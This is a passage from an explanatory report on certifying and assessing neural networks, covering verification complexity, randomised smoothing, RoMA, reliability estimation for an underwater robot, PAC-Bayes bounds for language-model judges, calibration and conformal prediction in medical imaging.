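Researchers usually report an image classifier's certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no change within a set limit alters the answer. In the competition report, Kaulen gives figures for networks trained to be easy to certify, which are among the best of their kind. One such network correctly classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Its certified accuracy is 66.0 per cent when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another network, trained for changes of 8 steps,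 has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

The verifier accounts for part of the shortfall. With a wider network and the 2-step limit, α,β-CROWN could not decide 14.3 per cent of the images within 1,000 seconds each. The wider network's certified accuracy, 60.3 per cent, is lower than the narrower network's, but the wider network may still be more robust.

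### The complexity of verification

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete: it is NP-hard, but a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Katz and colleagues proved the hardness by translating 3-SAT into this problem. 3-SAT is the problem of setting each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

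The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause "p or q or r", a ReLU neuron calculates 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clause results, and the formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal to the number of clauses. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

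NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. NP-completeness also does not establish how slow the worst case must be. To bound that time, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any lower bound on verification time that assumed the hypothesis is no longer supported.

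The refutation does not provide a fast verifier. Verification is still NP-complete, because the proof of NP-completeness does not rely on the hypothesis, and nobody knows whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. To use the new 3-SAT algorithm on a network, an engineer would first have to convert the network's arithmetic into a logical formula with many variables per neuron. With so many variables, the total time could be longer than existing tools need, even with a slower rate of growth.

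### Randomised smoothing

A developer can avoid analysing a large classifier's neurons by certifying a modified version of it. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem behind the method, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, then no change to the image shorter than R can alter the answer, where

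R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, and R is 0.64.

A change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the region where the classifier returns the top label has a flat boundary, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. If 90 per cent of the cloud lies inside the region, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 0.64. A shift of that length puts the centre on the boundary, so the top label and one other label each get 50 per cent.

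The radius is a total length, like the limit in Huang's robustness formula. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows all of them to change at once by only 0.0017 each, which is less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the developer estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, but it covers every change within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, a developer who wants 99.9 per cent confidence can claim only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 samples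 each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies it but runs the original network once per image to save time has no certificate for the network it uses. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Many developers therefore remove the noise with a separate model before classification, which lets them use a strong existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier that labels 88.6 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly without noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues also train the classifier to cope with the noise remover's errors, and reported the highest certified accuracy to date on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for changes measured by total length.

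Another approach restricts the design of large networks to give guarantees that hold with certainty. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 (about 1.41) for each unit of change in the input. If the top label leads by √2, no input change smaller than 1 can overturn it, and a single run of the network is enough to establish this. The ImageNet models have one to two billion parameters and improve on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 per cent at a radius of 1. However, developers must build the network this way from the start, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

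### Random perturbations and the RoMA method

Failures in use often come from ordinary disturbances, such as glare or a worn sensor, rather than attacks. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certificates for such disturbances based on a sampling method called RoMA. They argue that exact methods cannot handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 results show that this is too pessimistic for some properties, but RoMA also does not require access to the network's weights.

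The method works on one input at a time:

1. The tester applies many random perturbations of limited size to the input and runs the network on each result.
2. For each run, the tester records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label.
3. A statistical test checks whether these numbers follow a normal distribution. If they do not, the tester rescales them with a standard formula and tries again.
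4. From the mean and standard deviation, the tester calculates the probability that a random perturbation pushes a wrong label above a chosen threshold.

Suppose that in a thousand runs the highest wrong confidence averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and if the distribution is normal, the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. Without assuming normality, a thousand runs without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below three in a thousand. The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, where the tester has no data.

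RoMA has not been shown to be accurate for failure rates as low as one in a billion. On ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count is possible, Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact count. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. But if the figure means percentage points, as it does in their test on language models, it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. In the language-model test, which used random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but the data often failed the normality check, so the formal guarantee no longer applied.

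Levy and Perl suggest that a tester in this position could redefine the perturbations until the results are normally distributed. The mathematics would then hold, but the certificate would cover disturbances chosen to suit the method, which may not be the ones that occur on the road.

An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many randomly drawn images, such as photographs of pedestrians, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. Levy and Perl's example is an automatic braking system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion, a figure borrowed from aviation. The inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to limit the error to that size with 99 per cent confidence. Such a certificate is realistic for failure rates of perhaps one in a hundred, which require about 23,000 images by the same calculation.

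RoMA also differs from a verifier or a smoothing certificate because it measures robustness to random disturbances, and Levy and Perl make no claim about attackers. If one perturbation in a billion fools a network, a random disturbance will almost never hit it, but an attacker can search for it.

### Outside the certificate

All these certificates cover a stated set of changes, and realistic changes are hard to define as such a set. The 2026 competition included networks that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. The best tools decided 99 of the 100 tasks, but the camera moves very little (Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example). In another benchmark, a separate network generates distorted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks that the classifier reads all of them correctly. The generating network may still leave out some real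 distortions, exaggerate others or produce images that no camera would take.

Another gap is that most verifiers ignore rounding, which may differ between chips. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the limits exactly to prove another tool wrong. PyRAT, one of the leading tools, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

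A verifier can also contain bugs, and the competition detects a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, compared with 123 for the overall winner. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so the result could reflect either a better method or a faulty one. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

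For an aircraft, the largest limitation of these proofs is that they cover only the network. A proof about ACAS Xu assumes that the sensors report the right distance and speed, that the system selects the right one of the 45 networks, and that the aircraft follows the advice. Even if all this holds, the proof does not show that following the advice prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that identified the situations in which a table-based version of the system avoids collisions. Some newer tools, such as CORA, can analyse a network together with equations for how the vehicle moves. The resulting proof is closer to what a passenger or regulator cares about, but it holds only as far as the equations describe the real vehicle.

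## Generalisation: the failure rate of an underwater robot's vision system

The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a stated range, but they do not give the probability that a network will be wrong on its next input in use. An authority would particularly want this probability for a camera system, because engineers have no complete specification to verify. It depends on how well the network generalises, and developers can only estimate or bound it from samples. Huang's group at the University of Liverpool developed a method for estimating the probability and tried the method on a simulated autonomous underwater vehicle, a robot that carries out inspections without a pilot.

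### Four steps from cells to a failure rate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, define the failure rate as the probability that a network misclassifies the next input. An assessor estimates it in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells, each small enough that everything in it has the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use. These frequencies make up the operational profile.
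3. Estimate the network's error rate in each cell by running it on random inputs from that cell.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate, and add up the results.

A real assessment needs a great many cells, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose they represent clear water, cloudy water and near-darkness.

| Cell | Frequency in use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
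| Clear water | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Cloudy water | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Near-darkness | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The network misclassifies about 1.3 per cent of its inputs, and three-quarters of those errors come from the rarest cell. A test set with equal numbers of images from each cell would give an error rate of 7 per cent, about five times the actual rate. The failure rate is also sensitive to the profile. If near-darkness makes up 10 per cent of the inputs and clear water 65 per cent, the same network's failure rate rises to 2.3 per cent.

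An error in a cell whose inputs never occur in use adds nothing to the total. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore criticise testers who search for failures without considering the operational profile, because they may use most of their testing budget on inputs that the system will rarely receive.

The third step resembles the local robustness checks described earlier, but it compares the network's answers with the correct label, because a robust network can still be consistently wrong. Huang's slides summarise the model as "Reliability = Generalisation × Local Robustness", which is best read as loose shorthand for the weighted sum.

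### What the estimate assumes

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network must classify points in a square with sides of length 1. They calculated from the distances between points with different labels that a cell could be up to 0.004013 wide, and chose a width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 cells. They estimated the profile using kernel density estimation, a standard technique that places a small smooth bump over each data point and adds the bumps together. This works only if the data points are a random sample of what the system will receive. Training data often aren't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples for each label.

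Cells without data are harder to assess because nobody knows their correct label. The assessor runs the network on random inputs from the cell and takes its most common answer as correct, assuming that the network does better than chance in every cell. If the network is wrong on 80 per cent of a cell's inputs and always gives the same wrong label, the assessor takes that label as correct and estimates the error rate at 20 per cent. A network is also most likely to be wrong in cells without data. Where a cell contains data points with different labels, the assessor cautiously sets its error rate to 1.

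The method also produces an upper bound by combining the uncertainty in all the estimates. Suppose the assessor knows the three frequencies exactly, and measured the error rate in near-darkness on 100 inputs and the other two error rates on 10,000 each. The 95 per cent upper bound is then 0.0166. Nearly all of the margin above 0.0132 comes from the small number of tests in near-darkness, so more tests in clear water would hardly lower the bound.

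This calculation is misleading for very reliable networks. If every sampled input in a cell passes, the simple estimator in the Siemens example gives an error rate of zero and a variance of zero, as if the assessor were certain. Zhao and colleagues chose that estimator for brevity and mention a more elaborate one, but an authority should check which one an assessor has used.

Images have too many dimensions to search completely, a problem that global optimisation also faces. Splitting each of 784 pixels' values into just two ranges would give about 10²³⁶ cells, so an assessor can test only a tiny sample of them. Zhao and colleagues call their answers to the problems of scale and missing labels "preliminary/compromised solutions".

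### The underwater missions

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021) applies the model to the underwater vehicle in simulation. According to Huang, the vehicle carries out an inspection mission with several waypoints and then docks. Each mission includes six simulated objects, including a pipe, a barrel and a docking cage, and the noise level changes during the mission. The vision network must recognise the objects, and its estimated failure rate becomes evidence in an assurance case for the whole vehicle.

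The study reports the network's average precision, a common score for object detectors. It plots the vehicle's estimated failure rates without stating the numbers in the text, though it does give numerical failure rates for two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also lists seven assumptions behind the estimates. The case study shows that an assessor can carry out the procedure on a robot's vision system, but it is weak evidence about how often a real vehicle would fail, because the operational profile came from a simulator and real water may be darker or cloudier.

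A failure rate per image is also different from a failure rate per mission. If the failure rate per image is 0.0132, a vehicle that takes 1,000 images will misclassify about 13 of them. Whether any of these errors matters depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the classifications. For example, the vehicle might act only when several images in a row are classified the same way.

### Testing on held-out data

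An assessor can avoid cells by testing the finished network on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which is why 3,000 inputs without a violation supported a limit of one in a thousand in the earlier example.

Showing a failure rate of one in a billion, the aviation figure mentioned earlier, would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one image per second. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion. The trials must also be independent, but successive frames from an underwater camera are nearly identical, so three billion frames provide far fewer than three billion independent trials.

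Counting evidence from outside the test can reduce the number of trials needed. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines partial knowledge from development, such as verification results, with data from operation. Where that knowledge leaves several possibilities open, the prediction is calculated for the worst one. This is cautious about what the assessor doesn't know, but a mistaken belief about the development evidence would still make the result too optimistic.

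### PAC-Bayes bounds

Held-out examples cannot be used for training, which is a real cost when labels are scarce. A PAC-Bayes bound lets a developer use the same examples for training and for the certificate, and adds a penalty for how much the model learned from them. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a version that can be written as

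R ≤ (1 − e^−(cR̂ + B)) / (1 − e^−c), where B = (K + ln((2 + √(2n)) / β)) / n

The terms are as follows:

- R is the true error rate on new inputs from the same source, which nobody knows.
- R̂ is the error rate on the n training examples.
- K measures how far the trained model departs from a prior, a set of weightings over possible models that the developer fixed before seeing the data. For a single compressed model, K is at most slightly more than its length in bits multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69).
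- β is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, usually 0.05.
- c is any positive number. The bound holds for all values of c at once, so the developer can pick the one that gives the lowest result.

The penalty depends on length because there are few short descriptions. A small set of models is unlikely to include one that fits the data well by luck, but an enormous set almost certainly will.

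Lamb and colleagues certify "judges", language models that check whether another model's answers are safe. They start with an existing judge and train only a small set of additional numbers, called an adaptor. Their most compact adaptor takes up 80 bits: one trained 2-bit number for each of the judge's 32 layers, plus a 16-bit scale that all the layers share.

Their smallest dataset has 792 examples. The length of 80 bits gives K = 63.1, including a few bits that mark where the description ends. The logarithm adds 6.7, so B = 69.8/792 = 0.088. If the judge is wrong on 10 per cent of the training examples, the best value of c is about 1.2, and the bound is

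(1 − e^−0.208) / (1 − e^−1.2) = 0.188/0.699 = 0.269

The developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the judge is wrong on at most 27 per cent of new cases. If each layer had its own 16-bit scale, the adaptor would take up 576 bits and the bound would rise to 59 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

Ordinary testing gives a much tighter bound in this example. A developer who held out 200 of the 792 examples and measured the same 10 per cent error rate could claim a maximum of about 14 per cent. The PAC-Bayes bound is attractive only if losing those 200 examples would seriously harm training. Another reason to calculate it, according to Lamb and colleagues, is that a held-out test offers little insight into why a model generalises, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound relates generalisation to the simplicity of what the model learned.

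### From handwritten digits to language models

For a long time such bounds were vacuous for neural networks, meaning that they guaranteed only what was already known, such as that the error rate is at most 100 per cent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the immense number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 by searching for the distribution over weights that minimised the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that their result covered a three-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The bound applied to a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random from a distribution, whereas most developers use one fixed set of weights.

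In 2024, researchers obtained generalisation bounds for large language models by compressing the models. According to the same 2025 paper, these bounds hold for the compressed model and may not hold for the original. For example, a bound for a version of Llama 2 with weights stored in 2 bits does not cover the full version that people use. Similarly, a guarantee from randomised smoothing applies to the smoothed model and may not apply to the original.

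The 2026 bounds mostly avoid the difficulty by leaving a large model unchanged and counting only the adaptor. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for adapted versions of Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These bounds apply to predictions of single tokens (words or parts of words), so they do not directly limit how often a whole answer is wrong.

Lamb and colleagues bound the error rate of whole decisions for five judges with up to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the compact adaptors have certified error rates of 16.9 to 22.6 per cent. Ordinary adaptors get no useful bound even with that much data, because they take up between 0.8 and 28 million bits. However, the compact adaptors make errors on 2.1 to 6.7 per cent more of the test cases than the ordinary ones.

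Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check. They train a large adaptor by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then train a much smaller one to imitate it. The bound depends only on the smaller adaptor, so the first can have as many parameters as necessary to find a good solution. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 per cent below the measured accuracy. It is 9 to 51 per cent above the model's accuracy before training, so the bound establishes that the model learned something that carries over to new tasks.

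These guarantees are useful for a model that answers questions, but an error rate of one in six is far too high for an aircraft or an unattended robot. The bounds are also valid only if the prior, including the unchanged base model, does not depend on the certification data. This condition would fail if the base model's developers had already trained it on the same public examples, so an authority would need records of the base model's training data as well as the adaptor.

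### When the inputs change

The reliability model, the held-out test and the PAC-Bayes bound all assume that future inputs resemble the sampled ones. Formally, this usually means that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. The confidence levels account for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for later changes in operating conditions. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes that can impair a learned component after deployment and lead to accidents.

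The University of Michigan Hospital experienced such a change, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 it had to deactivate the model, because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the patient population and the model was producing spurious alerts. Epic's model was a simpler kind of statistical model than a deep network, but a certificate based on patients from before the pandemic would have become invalid for either.

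A company that uses a language-model judge can itself cause a change of distribution. Lamb and colleagues count a new version of the monitored model, a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives) or a new mix of users' questions as such a change. Each requires a new calculation, so a company that updates its chatbot every month would need a new certificate every month.

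The calculation is easy when the developer has labelled examples from the new conditions. Zhu and colleagues show that if the developer chose the model without using those examples, the penalty for the adaptor's length disappears and the calculation becomes an ordinary held-out test. Without new labels, their bounds do not hold under the new conditions, however much data the developer had from the old ones.

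### Monitoring in use

Run-time monitoring checks a system's inputs and outputs while it operates, so it can reveal that the assumption behind a certificate has failed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* covers re-estimating the operational profile during use, which doesn't require knowing the correct labels. If the robot's records show that 15 per cent of its inputs come from near-darkness and only 60 per cent from clear water, the estimated failure rate rises from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent, and the operator can recall the robot before it makes a serious mistake.

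A monitor can also trigger a safe response. Suppose the robot stops and waits whenever the monitor detects near-darkness. Only the other two cells then contribute to the failure rate, which falls to 0.32 per cent. If the monitor misses a tenth of the dark images, the rate is 0.42 per cent, less than a third of the original. The benefit depends on having a safe response, which is easier to provide for a robot that can wait in still water than for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

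Re-estimating the profile changes only the weights in the sum. A scratched camera lens may raise the error rate within each cell without changing the frequencies, and the assessor will not detect this without new labels. An input that belongs to no tested cell has no measured error rate, so the monitor must treat it as unknown. A monitor that compares new images with old ones cannot detect a change in the right answer, for example when an operator replaces a harmless barrel with one that looks identical but that the robot should avoid.

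## Uncertainty: medical image readers trusted without explanations

A failure rate describes a network's answers as a whole, but a doctor judging one scan also wants to know how likely the network is to be wrong about that scan. Most classifiers give each label a score between 0 and 1. Doctors can treat this score as a probability only if the network is calibrated, which means, for example, that labels with a score of 0.8 are correct 80 per cent of the time.

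### Calibration

Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a network's predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network reads 100 scans. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95 per cent, but 51 answers (85 per cent) are right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 70 per cent, and 28 answers (also 70 per cent) are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

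A low calibration error does not make a network useful. If a network predicted the population's average risk of breast cancer for every woman, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide whose mammogram needs a closer look.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as networks became more accurate. It found that temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. This method divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two labels, a raw score z becomes the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). A raw score of 2 gives 88 per cent when T is 1, 73 per cent when T is 2 and 92 per cent when T is 0.8. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Changing T alters the confidence but not which label has the higher probability.

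A correction that suits one hospital may not suit another. For *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The networks were underconfident on 202 validation images from CheXpert, so the best T was below 1 in every case. Applying the same T values to the MIMIC-CXR images raised average confidence in wrong answers by about 3 to 4 percentage points.

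This rise follows from the arithmetic, because a T below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a finding. The more informative result is that the correction brought no benefit, since the expected calibration error changed by at most 0.006 in either direction. Choosing a different method may not help either. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranks seven calibration methods on medical image models. For most models that read retinal photographs, a method's rank on the original data did little or nothing to predict its rank on data from elsewhere.

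### Split conformal prediction

Temperature scaling carries no guarantee even at the original hospital. Conformal prediction does, because it replaces the single answer with a set of labels and controls how often the set contains the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration images and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, it works like this:

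1. The developer sets aside 99 labelled images that the network never saw in training.
2. For each image, the developer subtracts from 1 the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2, so a high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n images and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
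4. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, this means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose the network assigns a photograph of a skin lesion probabilities of 0.62 for a harmless mole, 0.28 for melanoma and 0.10 for a benign keratosis. The prediction set contains mole and melanoma, so the dermatologist knows that the network has not ruled out cancer.

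The guarantee comes from counting. Take the new image's score for its correct label, which nobody knows yet, and put it among the other 99. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. In 90 of those positions it does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of 90 per cent. (This ignores ties, which can only raise the probability.)

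The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate, so it holds for any model. A bad model produces larger sets. If its scores were pure noise and there were ten possible labels, a typical set would contain nine of them, chosen at random. Such sets would be worthless, although coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, would still be 90 per cent.

The 90 per cent is an average over calibration samples as well as patients. A developer who happened to draw 99 unusually easy images would set the threshold too low. With 99 images, a threshold's true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of the target, and with 999 it is within about 1 point.

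A more serious problem is that average coverage can hide poor coverage for some groups of patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a clinic where 95 per cent of patients are white and 5 per cent are black. Coverage of 92 per cent for white patients and 62 per cent for black patients would satisfy a 90 per cent guarantee. The paper also reports a similar imbalance between diagnoses in a set of skin images with seven conditions. The overall guarantee held only because the prediction sets covered ordinary moles more often than required, while coverage for every other condition, including melanoma, fell short. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately for each group or disease, if they have enough labelled images of each.

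The guarantee is also less informative when there are few labels. If the only options are "cancer" and "benign", a set containing both is always correct but doesn't help the doctor. A system could reach 90 per cent coverage by giving a correct single label in 80 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 10 per cent and both labels in 10 per cent. It could also reach 90 per cent by giving both labels in 90 per cent of cases and a wrong single label in the rest, so that every single label it gave would be wrong.

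### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used such two-label sets in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained an AI system on 6,951 prostate biopsies to detect cancer and calibrated it on 837 more, treating benign and cancerous biopsies separately. They set the confidence level at 99.9 per cent. When a prediction set contained both labels, the system flagged the biopsy for a pathologist instead of giving a diagnosis.

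| Test biopsies | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with rare types of tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The error rates in the table count flagged biopsies as successes. The system diagnosed only 36 of the rare biopsies by itself and got three (8 per cent) wrong. The pathologists who take over the flagged biopsies also make mistakes, at a rate that Olsson and colleagues put at 2 per cent for pathologists in general. That rate would add three or four errors among the 175 flagged ordinary biopsies, and probably more, because the system tends to flag the hard ones. The system and pathologists together would still make far fewer errors than the 14 that the AI made alone.

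The calibration set contained too few cancers to guarantee 99.9 per cent. With n calibration cases, the standard method can guarantee at most n/(n + 1) unless it always includes the label. The set's 366 cancers were enough for 99.7 per cent, but 99.9 per cent would have required 999. The system made one error on the ordinary biopsies, missing one of 354 cancers, which is about what one would expect from a 99.7 per cent guarantee.

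Mehrtens and colleagues object to the whole design and cite this study as an example. Conformal prediction limits the error rate across all biopsies, but a hospital that acts on the single-label answers needs to know the error rate among those answers. A system with 99.9 per cent coverage could flag 999 of 1,000 biopsies and be wrong about the only one it diagnoses. They recommend selective classification, in which the developer chooses a confidence cut-off and proves that, with a stated probability, answers above it reach a certain accuracy. The good result on the 794 biopsies still stands as an ordinary held-out test.

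### Coverage at another hospital

Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on the images being exchangeable, and a new scanner is enough to break that condition. Olsson and colleagues found that the guarantee failed on biopsies from a different scanner and from two outside laboratories. A statistical test could detect the change after 49 biopsies from the new scanner, 10 from one outside laboratory and 12 from the other.

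*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) measures how far coverage can fall when networks grade diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale. With a target of 90 per cent, the simplest method, used with the smallest network, covered 90.5 per cent of images from the original source but 65.7 per cent of images from another clinic. For severe disease, coverage at that clinic was 30 per cent. Requiring every set to consist of neighbouring grades raised coverage of severe disease to 71 per cent, and the average set grew from 1.4 grades to 1.9.

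About 5 per cent of the images used to train the networks showed severe disease, compared with 18 per cent of those from the other clinic. A change in the mix of diseases can lower coverage even if the images look the same, just as more time in near-darkness raised the underwater robot's failure rate.

Acceptable overall coverage can hide the same kind of failure. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) moved a skin-image model to a new collection, where an existing conformal method covered 96 per cent of the cases it accepted. Coverage was only 77 per cent for actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. Their method uses validation data to find diseases at risk of low coverage and gives each a separate threshold, which raised measured coverage for actinic keratosis to 97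 per cent. The method's proof does not extend to the new collection, so this coverage is not guaranteed.

A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on its own images. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 tumour images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 outside images brought coverage to 90.2 per cent for a target of 90, and to 94.6 per cent for a target of 95. Recalibration needs labelled images, which are hard to collect for rare diseases. A separate 90 per cent guarantee for one disease requires at least nine local cases of it, and a useful guarantee requires many more.

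A hospital that does not recalibrate can at least treat a drop in coverage as a warning. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) proposes this for models that predict kidney disease from patient records. In a new population, coverage fell to between 22 and 25 per cent, against a target of 90. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so a doctor could not have noticed the problem from the answers alone. To measure coverage, the hospital needs to know the true diagnoses of some patients.

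### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Patients care about what happens when doctors use the system, which conformal guarantees don't cover because they concern labels. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the Swedish MASAI breast screening trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening.

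In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a deep-learning system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain how the score sorted the readings:

- One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
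- For scores from 8 to 10, about 30 per cent of examinations, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without the marks before they looked at them with the marks.
- The system flagged the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.

The developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, which makes the score a ranking and not a calibrated probability. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations with known outcomes (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). About 6 per cent of examinations with a score of 10 were followed by a cancer diagnosis, either from the screening itself or within two years, compared with about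 one in 860 of those with scores from 1 to 7.

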